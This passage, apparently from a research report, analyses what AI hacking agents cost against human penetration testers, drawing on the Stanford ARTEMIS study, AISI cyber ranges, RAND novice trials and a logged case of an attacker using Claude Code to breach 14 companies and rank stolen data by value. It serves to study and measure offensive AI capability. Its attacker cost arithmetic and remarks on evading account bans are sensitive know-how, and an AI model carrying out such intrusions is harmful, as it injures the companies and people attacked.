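| ARTEMIS, $18 version | $182 | 6 | $30 | $3.42 |
| ARTEMIS, $59 version | $590 | 9 | $66 | $6.20 |
| Average person at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | $9.80 |
| First-placed person at $60 an hour | $600 | 13 | $46 | $5.39 |
| Fourth-placed person at $60 an hour | $600 | 13 | $46 | $6.99 |
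| Average person at the $2,000 fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 | $32.66 |
| Average person at $23 an hour | $230 | 6.9 | $33 | $3.76 |
| First-placed person at $23 an hour | $230 | 13 | $18 | $2.06 |

Both versions cost less per finding than the average person would at an American wage, and the gap is much larger at the $2,000 the researchers actually paid. But at $60 an hour, the two people with 13 findings each would cost less per finding than the $59 version. At the $23 an hour in the dark-web adverts, they would cost less than both versions, and the average person would cost only about $3 more per finding than the $18 version.

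The break-even calculation used for success rates also gives the wage at which a person and an agent cost the same per finding. For the average person in this study, that wage is about $21 an hour against the $18 version of the agent and $45 against the $59 version. For the two most productive people, it is about $39 and $85, respectively. Someone hiring an average tester in the United States would therefore save money with either version, but someone who already employs an excellent tester at $60 an hour would save money only with the cheaper version.

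Weighting findings by difficulty changes some of these results. The fourth-placed person cost less per finding than the $59 version but more per point, because they reported many known flaws in outdated software, which earned few points for difficulty. The winner was cheaper than the $59 version on both measures. If only the difficulty points count, the winner cost $8.90 per point, close to the $18 version's $7.52.

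The winner's figures also look better than they should, because that person had studied the public part of the network extensively before the timed work began. If that study took five hours, which is a guess, including it would raise the cost per finding from $46 to $69.

Neither agent was especially fast. The $18 version produced 0.6 valid findings an hour and the $59 version 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the average person and 1.3 for the best two. But Jones reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours, and an operator who wanted faster results could run several copies at once.

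However, several copies of ARTEMIS might mostly find the same flaws. The ten people found 49 different flaws between them, and most were each found by only one or two people. Paying all ten at $60 an hour would have cost about $122 per distinct flaw. Lin and colleagues ran each version of ARTEMIS only once, so nobody knows how much a second run would have added.

### Where each side did better

ARTEMIS was good at following up leads. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, it started a sub-agent to investigate while the rest of the work continued. It ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average, and eight at its busiest. The human testers had to choose which leads to pursue, and one of the strongest noticed a badly configured directory server, made a note to come back to it and never did.

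The agent also had an advantage with old equipment. Six of the ten professionals got into a server's management page through a factory-set password. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

Graphical interfaces were much harder for ARTEMIS. Eight of the professionals found a web page that gave them control of a Windows machine without a password. ARTEMIS reached the same machine, looked up known flaws in its software, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in to another device when it had only been sent back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

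That episode also shows that ARTEMIS was weak at extending its access. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to reach the next, while ARTEMIS usually submitted what it had and moved on. Other tests have found similar problems. In the web-security challenges that Irregular ran with Wiz, agents given many targets cost 2 to 2.5 times as much per success as agents given one. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* attributes this to the agents jumping between sites, while the human tester concentrated on the promising ones. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

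Better vision should fix some of this. But the study lists separate flaws, which gives little evidence of how far either side could have gone beyond the first machine.

### The hint experiment

Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS had missed flaws because it couldn't exploit them or because it hadn't recognised them. They picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and ran the $18 version on each one five times. Each attempt lasted up to two hours and came with a different amount of help. The least helpful hint named only the machine.

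ARTEMIS found the intended flaw in eight of the 20 attempts, and found each of the four flaws at least once. It succeeded in three of four attempts with the fullest hints, two of four with medium hints, two of four with low hints, and one of eight with the two vaguest kinds. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which hints led to one of the flaws. ARTEMIS failed more often when it submitted more reports, probably because it found something trivial on the machine and stopped looking for the intended flaw.

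The researchers concluded that the agent mainly struggled to spot the flaw, and could usually do the technical work after that. The results fit that explanation, but each combination was tried only once, so some of the pattern could be luck. At $18.21 an hour, all 20 attempts cost at most $728, or $91 per success. That is cheap for flaws the agent had missed in its main run, but it excludes the cost of the person who knew where to look.

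This suggests that an attacker could have one expert point many cheap agents at promising machines. The experiment doesn't show whether ARTEMIS missed these flaws by chance. If it did, a few more unaided runs could replace the expert.

### Unpaid labour and other limits

A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The hourly price covers neither person's time. The team's observers were computer science students. At an assumed $20 an hour, one observer would add $200 to each ten-hour run, bringing the two versions to $64 and $88 per valid finding. At $60 an hour, the added $600 would bring both to about $130, well above the average person's $87.

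A company testing its own live systems would probably need an observer, at least at first, while an attacker who doesn't care about breaking things could do without one. The saving may therefore be larger for criminals than for their victims.

With checking at $15 per report, the $18 version costs $58 per valid finding and the $59 version costs $84. The two most productive people, whose reports were all valid, cost $61 with the same checking. The $18 version was clearly cheaper than them before checking, but is only $3 cheaper after it. However, Lin and colleagues have published the code for ARTEMIS, so the next user doesn't have to pay to build it.

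If the IT staff had blocked the actions that their security systems flagged, the cost per success would have risen for both agents and people, but we can't tell from the study whose would have risen more. Jones calls the network "hardened", but that seems too strong, since all ten people found at least one critical flaw and six of them got in with a factory-set password.

The samples are too small for statistical tests, and a single finding could change the rankings. Without one 14-point finding, the $59 version would have dropped from second to fourth. One more or one fewer such finding would have put the $18 version anywhere from sixth to ninth. An appendix describes a second version of the scaffold, designed after the team compared ARTEMIS with one of the strongest testers on this network. If the scored runs used that version, the agent had some indirect help from that tester.

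Ten hours is also short for a penetration test. More time might have favoured the professionals, who tend to build on earlier findings, or the agent, which was still producing results near the end.

### Newer tests

Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because the university fixed the flaws before the paper came out. The models it tested are certainly out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built.

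The security company Sophos ran the closest later test on a live network. In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here's what it found*, McKerchar describes how Sophos staff gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to one of the company's older networks. The agent produced 23 useful findings and cut one phase, a survey of the system that manages Windows accounts, from three days to three hours. At eight hours a day and $60 an hour, that would save about $1,260 in wages.

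But the team spent most of its time building safeguards, and people had to approve some of the agent's actions. The agent also set off many alerts, because nobody had tried to make it stealthy. Sophos did not publish the cost of the run or a direct comparison with human testers, so the result supports the claim that agents save time but doesn't show how much money they save.

Findings cost much less on a practice network full of deliberate flaws. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Opus cost $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding with a scaffold. The newest version cost the most per finding but found the most flaws, 31 for a total of $112.40. Without the scaffold, it found 18 at $8.26 each.

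The study estimates that a junior tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400 for the same work, or 10 to 21 times as much. This illustrative estimate assumes 8 to 16 hours at $150 an hour, and no human took the test. At $60 an hour, the ratio falls to between four and nine. Part of the drop from ARTEMIS's $30 per finding may reflect better models, but flaws are also much easier to find on a network built to contain them.

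The largest 2026 comparison with human testers is less favourable to agents. NetSPI and Synack, which sell penetration tests, ran 22 agent set-ups on five web applications between May and August and compared them with 425 assessments by 88 testers from their training programme. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* that the best model found 44 percent of the known flaws, against 49 percent for entry-level testers. One agent with access to source code submitted 87 reports where there were 32 known flaws. Checking the 55 extra reports at $15 each would cost $825.

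The two companies have an obvious interest in people remaining necessary, and web applications are a narrower target than Stanford's network. Still, the five-point gap between the agent and an entry-level tester could easily be worth accepting if the agent is much cheaper, but the coverage doesn't include prices.

The same study found that on every application, a person and an agent together found more than either did alone. On one application, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 known types of flaw, and together they found all 26. Security vendors also found that the strongest models of spring 2026 did best alongside experienced researchers who could guide them and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that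 in contests run by the training company Hack The Box, teams using AI were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

Professionals already work this way. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the industry body CREST, which found that 81 percent of firms offering tests modelled on real attackers use AI beyond the experimental stage, though they give it limited autonomy. The $60 an hour in the ARTEMIS comparison may therefore soon pay for a person who uses several agents, and the human side of the comparison will then have to include the cost of the agents' tokens.

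## Buying progress with tokens: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Nobody knows how much further ARTEMIS would have got on Stanford's network with ten times the money. On its own cyber ranges, AISI can measure the effect of extra spending by running the same agent with different token budgets. The results give a fair idea of how much of an intrusion an operator can buy with tokens alone. Since December 2026, they have also included prices for runs that reached the goal.

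### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking complete control of it. AISI planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain, so a route to the end always exists. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the spam and stolen passwords that gangs like Black Basta used to get in.

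Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. It also contains ordinary IT systems, which themselves turned out to be an obstacle.

In March 2026, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI published results for seven models in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With 10 million tokens a run, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

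The share of steps completed overstates how close the agents came to finishing the corporate attack, because the later steps take longer. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about six for the first 22 steps, which the best run completed. That averages about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The best run therefore completed 69 percent of the steps, but those steps account for only about 43 percent of the estimated expert time.

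### What ten times the tokens bought

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 percent, and the researchers saw no plateau. They describe the relationship as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. If an agent averages *S*₀ steps with a budget of *T*₀ tokens, then with *T* tokens it averages

*S* = *S*₀ + *b* × log₂(*T*/*T*₀),

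where *b* is the gain from one doubling.

Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 16 steps with up to 100 million. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added just under two steps. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token Opus 4.6 run costs roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. The table below applies the formula at that price, and its last row goes beyond the budgets AISI tested.

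| Token budget | Average steps | Cost of the run | Cost of each extra step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 9.8 | $8.50 | |
| 20 million | 11.7 | $17 | $4.60 |
| 40 million | 13.5 | $34 | $9.10 |
| 80 million | 15.4 | $68 | $18 |
| 160 million | 17.3 | $136 | $36 |

Each time the token budget doubles, so does the cost of an extra step. The sums are tiny at the top of the table but soon become significant. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 930 million tokens, or $790, to average 22 steps, and about 38 billion tokens, or over $30,000, to average all 32. An expert's 14 hours would cost $840 at the American wage of $60 an hour. The $30,000 figure is uncertain because the trend could steepen or flatten, but simply buying more tokens was clearly a poor way to finish this range with an early-2026 model.

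Using a better model was a much cheaper way to complete more steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps within the same 100 million tokens. Two months of progress by the developers raised the average as much as a ninefold increase in spending would have. An attacker who isn't in a hurry may do better to wait for the next model than to double spending on the current one a few more times.

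Still, Folkerts and colleagues point out that an operator needs no particular technical sophistication to raise the token budget. Someone who knows nothing about the obstacle at step 12 can sometimes get past it by letting the agent run longer. AISI's agents also solved some narrower hacking tasks, about 8 percent of the total, only with more than 10 million tokens.

### Long jobs need long runs

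Some tasks take a minimum number of tokens to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looks at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and finds that this number rises with the time a skilled person would need. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, although together they would have cost as much as one run of 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues found an advantage in splitting a large budget into shorter attempts, but it can apply here only if each attempt is long enough to reach the end.

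The comparison with people depends heavily on how steeply the token requirement rises with the length of the job. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a job that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so the agent's price relative to the person's stays the same. With 0.7, it needs only about five times as many, so agents become relatively cheaper as jobs get longer.

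But AISI's rules of thumb seem to show token use rising faster with task length than its exponent implies. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. If those figures are taken literally, a 60-fold increase in human time multiplies the tokens by about a thousand, and people would be cheaper than AI for the longest jobs. The figures are only orders of magnitude, though, and if "thousands" means 50,000, they mostly agree with the exponent. AISI had yet to publish the full analysis. Until it does, extrapolating from a 20-machine range to an operation that takes a team several weeks is risky.

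Extra tokens don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens are most useful when an agent can check its own work, as it often can in hacking, where a login attempt either works or fails.

### The first complete runs, and what they were worth

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions in ten attempts, while AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged about 22 steps, matching Mythos Preview.

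AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but some of the apparent doubling could be luck.

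Comparing these runs with a person requires an estimate of the person's time, and AISI has given two for The Last Ones. It estimated 14 hours in the March paper and 20 hours for the same 32 steps in the April evaluation of Mythos Preview, which doesn't explain the change. AISI's later publications repeat the 20-hour figure. Neither estimate comes from timing people who attacked the range, so the difference may only reflect a new judgment of how fast an expert works.

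It makes surprisingly little difference to the conclusion. The table gives the break-even price of a run, assuming that the expert always succeeds:

| | Expert needs 14 hours | Expert needs 20 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's cost at $60 an hour | $840 | $1,200 |
| Break-even price of a run, 3 successes in 10 | $252 | $360 |
| Break-even price of a run, 6 successes in 10 | $504 | $720 |
| Expert's cost at $23 an hour (dark-web adverts) | $322 | $460 |
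| Break-even price of a run, 3 successes in 10 | $97 | $138 |
| Break-even price of a run, 6 successes in 10 | $193 | $276 |

AISI has not published a price per run for the models that finished the range. The $85 figure, which would be below all these break-even prices, is for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which didn't finish it. The number of tokens alone doesn't determine the price, because reused tokens are discounted. At the illustrative token prices from earlier, a run of 100 million tokens costs $81 if 90 percent are reused, 8 percent are new and 2 percent are written by the model, but $324 without the discount.

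At those two prices, a model that finishes six times in ten would cost $135 to $540 per success, and one that finishes three times in ten would cost $270 to $1,080. These estimates are rough and ignore the savings when a successful run stops early. A model with higher prices could cost more. Most of the range is still below the $840 to $1,200 that the expert would cost in the United States. If a gang can really hire a competent intruder for $23 an hour, the costs are closer.

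### Cheaper models that stall

Attackers who use open-weight models have no supplier that can close their accounts. AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that safeguards mostly didn't interfere.

They are also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token range run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with either Opus model. The savings were similar on narrow tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its own bills may have differed.)

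On those tasks, which were easy enough that there were no failures, DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore about 45 times cheaper per success. An attacker with equally easy targets has no reason to pay for a better model.

On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and ended up about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but the lower price helps only if at least one of the 71 gets past the point where DeepSeek stalls. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the technical ability for a particular step or because they lost track of a long operation. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, but the first would need a better model or a person.

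The low price also makes it hard to rule out that such a model is cheaper than an expert. Ten DeepSeek runs cost about $12, and the averages suggest that none of them finished. If so, the earlier rule (a success probably costs at least a third of the money spent without one) gives a lower bound of only $4 per success. It would take thousands of dollars of failed DeepSeek runs to show that a success costs as much as an expert.

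AISI estimated that the two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The range results suggested a wider gap than the narrow tasks did, but AISI has few ranges and so trusts those results less. It also warns that the lag up to mid-2026 doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

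### How fast the length of solvable tasks grows

AISI measures the pace of progress by estimating a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, at which the model has an 80 percent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes when AISI gave it 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI bases these estimates on the narrow tasks because two ranges are too few to fit a curve to.

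In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon, or the length of tasks models can solve, was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, which would multiply the horizon by almost six in a year. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above the trend.

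All those figures depend on the small budget, which AISI kept fixed to compare old models with new ones. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a larger budget makes progress look faster. For models from the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of roughly three months.

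The larger budget also raised the time horizon of the best current models from around two hours to around 14. Fourteen hours of an American tester's work cost $840. Fifty million tokens would cost $43 at the Opus price, and since the agent succeeds four times in five, a success would cost at most about $53. Even at three times that token price, the agent would cost less than a fifth as much as the tester.

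The estimates for long tasks are shaky, though. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set, so an attacker with access to several models might try an older one where the newest fails.

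### Zero Energy: a hardened network and a published price

By the summer AISI needed a harder test. With help from the security firm SpecterOps, it spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices. This time the builders didn't plant a way in, so an agent had to find a route they didn't know about.

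AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which suggests a true success rate above about 78 percent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, after an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so Sol's failures can't be explained by the refusals that had ruined its score in the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues.

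These runs finally provide a price for a finished job. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the medians from AISI's technical report:

| Model | Median time | Median cost of a solve | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 | $10 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. That is nearly three times the Opus price, but the run cost little because the model finished on its first attempt. Because no runs failed, the cost per success is the average cost of a run, which should be close to the median unless a few runs lasted for days.

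Several headlines used more flattering numbers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. An attacker would have to pay more to count on something like the faster time. Starting 12 runs at once and stopping them all when the first one finished would cost roughly $700 at the median hourly rate, about four times the price of a single typical run, and save ten hours.

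The five months that some coverage also contrasted with five hours went into building the range, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, so that contrast doesn't compare AI with human hackers either. None of the published results include a human attempt or an estimate of how long one would take, so the best available comparison is how much human time the same money would buy. The $168 would buy 2.8 hours of an American tester's work, 7.3 hours at the rate in the dark-web adverts, or less than an hour from a British security firm.

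A human tester would be very unlikely to take over a hardened network in one morning if it had no known way in. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had never seen on its ranges. People who can do that are among the most expensive in the field. So the agent was almost certainly cheaper, though nobody can say by how much.

A criminal can't get the same result just by paying $168, because AISI tested a pre-release version and OpenAI's public version has safeguards against this kind of use. According to Thesis9, OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for security users it has approved, and monitors them. Anyone else would have to find a way to get access or wait until an open-weight model can do the same. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, that wait would end between March and June 2027, but the lag is a poor guide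 after a jump this large.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the people who built the test hadn't expected a model to solve Zero Energy until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve them.

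### Nobody was fighting back

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time response. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI investigated alerts, blocked accounts or removed the intruder.

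The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real company's in other ways. A configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they in effect started with a foothold, though without passwords. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, to separate the cost of getting in from the cost of extending access.

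The absence of defenders probably matters most, because defenders would make slow attacks riskier. An agent that takes 43 hours instead of 15 costs only a bit more on an undefended range, but on a defended network it would also give defenders almost three times as long to notice it.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have an even chance of finding and removing the agent in any ten-hour period, and that the attacker can restart from the beginning with the same odds. A 15.4-hour run would then survive 34 percent of the time, and a 42.6-hour run only 5 percent. Including the partial runs that defenders cut short, GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success would rise from $168 to about $300, and GPT-6 Astra's from $429 to about $2,600. GPT-6 Astra, the slower model, would go from two and a half times as expensive as GPT-6.2 Astra to nearly nine times.

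The same arithmetic would make relying on log-linear scaling less effective. An operator who doubles the token budget usually also doubles the length of the run, and on a defended network the later tokens help only if the agent still has access. A cautious agent might avoid detection for longer by working more slowly, but the models had no reason to try this in AISI's ranges.

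## Agents in the hands of people without hacking skill

Specialists set up the tests at Stanford and AISI, though the agents then worked mostly alone. Most people who might want to break into a company lack that expertise. If an agent replaces the operator's skill, a beginner should do about as well as an expert using the same agent. If it only multiplies skill, both will improve but the expert will stay ahead, and a beginner who had almost no chance of success before will still have almost no chance with the agent.

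### RAND's two studies

The American research institute RAND gave the same hacking challenges to people using chatbots and, a few months later, to an agent working largely by itself.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the human study, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a whole operation. The tasks included moving through networks, exploiting operating systems and finding new vulnerabilities. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, a few of them in security. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

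AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished the chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it for novices, and 5 points higher for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show that AI was useless to novices. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't, so the margin of error on an 18-point gap would be about 20 points either way. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take roughly 100 to 120 novices in each group. The results on the harder chains are more informative, because many more people would have finished those chains if chatbots had made them manageable.

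AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences may also be due to chance. Refusals slowed people down, and half of those with AI had at least one query refused.

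In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

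| | People with chatbots | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Models | Leading models of about August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who ran the commands | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |
| Cost of tokens | Not comparable | Under $20 for the whole set |

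Conti paid an average of $10 an hour. At that rate, eight hours of a novice's time would cost a gang $80, more than four times the agent's total cost. The novice would also almost certainly fail the harder chains. If one novice in 50 succeeded (an invented rate), each success would cost $4,000.

However, no novices took part in the agent test. RAND's researchers ran Claude Code themselves, and a beginner might not notice that a process had hung or know what to do about it. Sperisen and colleagues reasonably infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, but they didn't test this. They accept that installing it may still daunt some people, though a chatbot can help with that.

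The test also had no active defenders. One model found and used progress that another model had already made on a target, so its time and cost figures for that target are lower than they would have been from a fresh start. The same could happen at a company that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in, since the next intruder's agent would have less to do.

### Why the agent did so much better

The models had improved between the two studies, and the agent ran its own commands, while the participants had to carry out the chatbot's suggestions themselves. RAND changed both the models and who ran the commands, so its results can't show how much each change mattered.

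Better models were certainly part of it. Just Security reports that leading models' success rate on Irregular's expert-level challenges rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60 percent by late autumn. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a similar jump in the capture-the-flag contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. Only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but 16 teams solved them all in 2026, and the top ten had fully automated the process.

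But the older models could already do more than RAND's participants got them to do. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 participants, most of them undergraduates, a chat assistant with three Claude models. They also ran each model in four autonomous agents, making 12 combinations.

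The best combination, which used Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points and would have placed second among the human teams. The run took roughly four hours and cost about $95 in tokens. With Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's participants had, the same agent scored 4,300 and would have placed fifth. Opus 4.1, an August 2025 model, could therefore beat most of these student teams when it ran its own commands.

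The comparison slightly overstates the agents' performance, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge and the second-place result came from the best of 12 combinations. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. With Haiku 3.5, the smallest of the three models, the winning agent scored only 1,100 points.

Claude Code, which anyone can install, would have come third with Sonnet 4.5. Two scaffolds that researchers built specifically for such contests did much worse, partly because they limited which tools the model could use. So a beginner doesn't need to spend thousands of dollars on a scaffold, at least for tasks like these.

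Participants had said beforehand that they would work through problems with the AI, but the chat logs show that they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They ran the suggested commands and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1 percent of the suggestions. A person who works like this slows the model down without adding any judgement. Many also left out details the model needed, which an agent could look for itself.

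Some of the weakest participants kept asking for a full solution in the same chat. This worked 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent overall for people with little AI experience. More attempts help less when the model's earlier mistakes are still in the chat, as the research on coding agents also found.

People who knew how to use AI did much better, succeeding at 62 percent of their tasks. Among participants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64 percent achieved intermediate or high scores. This suggests that AI experience can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. But the percentages imply that this group had only 11 people. Tang and colleagues also measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so some of it was probably hacking experience.

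The highest scorers still tended to know both subjects. They could tell the model which explanations were plausible and which results mattered. This helped most on the hard challenges, where novices and agents often pursued a wrong idea for too long.

Results from the NeuroGrid contest don't settle whether AI agents can replace hacking skill. In this 72-hour event run by Hack The Box, 73 percent of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, against 46 percent of 958 teams without them. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent were probably more skilled to begin with, so the agents may not explain the whole gap. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which suggests that AI replaces skill. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams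 but hinders rookies* (2026) instead reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, which suggests that AI helps most when its users are already skilled.

The best explanation for these results is that the value of expertise depends on the difficulty of the task. If an agent can do the whole job alone, an expert adds little and a beginner gets nearly the same result, but otherwise somebody has to notice and correct the agent's mistakes. Within about half a year, agents went from needing that help on RAND's harder chains to completing them alone, and the models that solved Zero Energy in December can presumably complete many more.

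### The attacker with 14 victims

In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS published evidence that an apparent beginner had used agents in real attacks. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that the attacker had broken into and used as a base. The logs and other files document intrusions into at least 14 companies.

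The attacker mostly used Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and occasionally OpenAI's Codex. His instructions were often as short as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, confirmed access and collected data. For each target it breached, it also wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. One of these documents, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by projected value.

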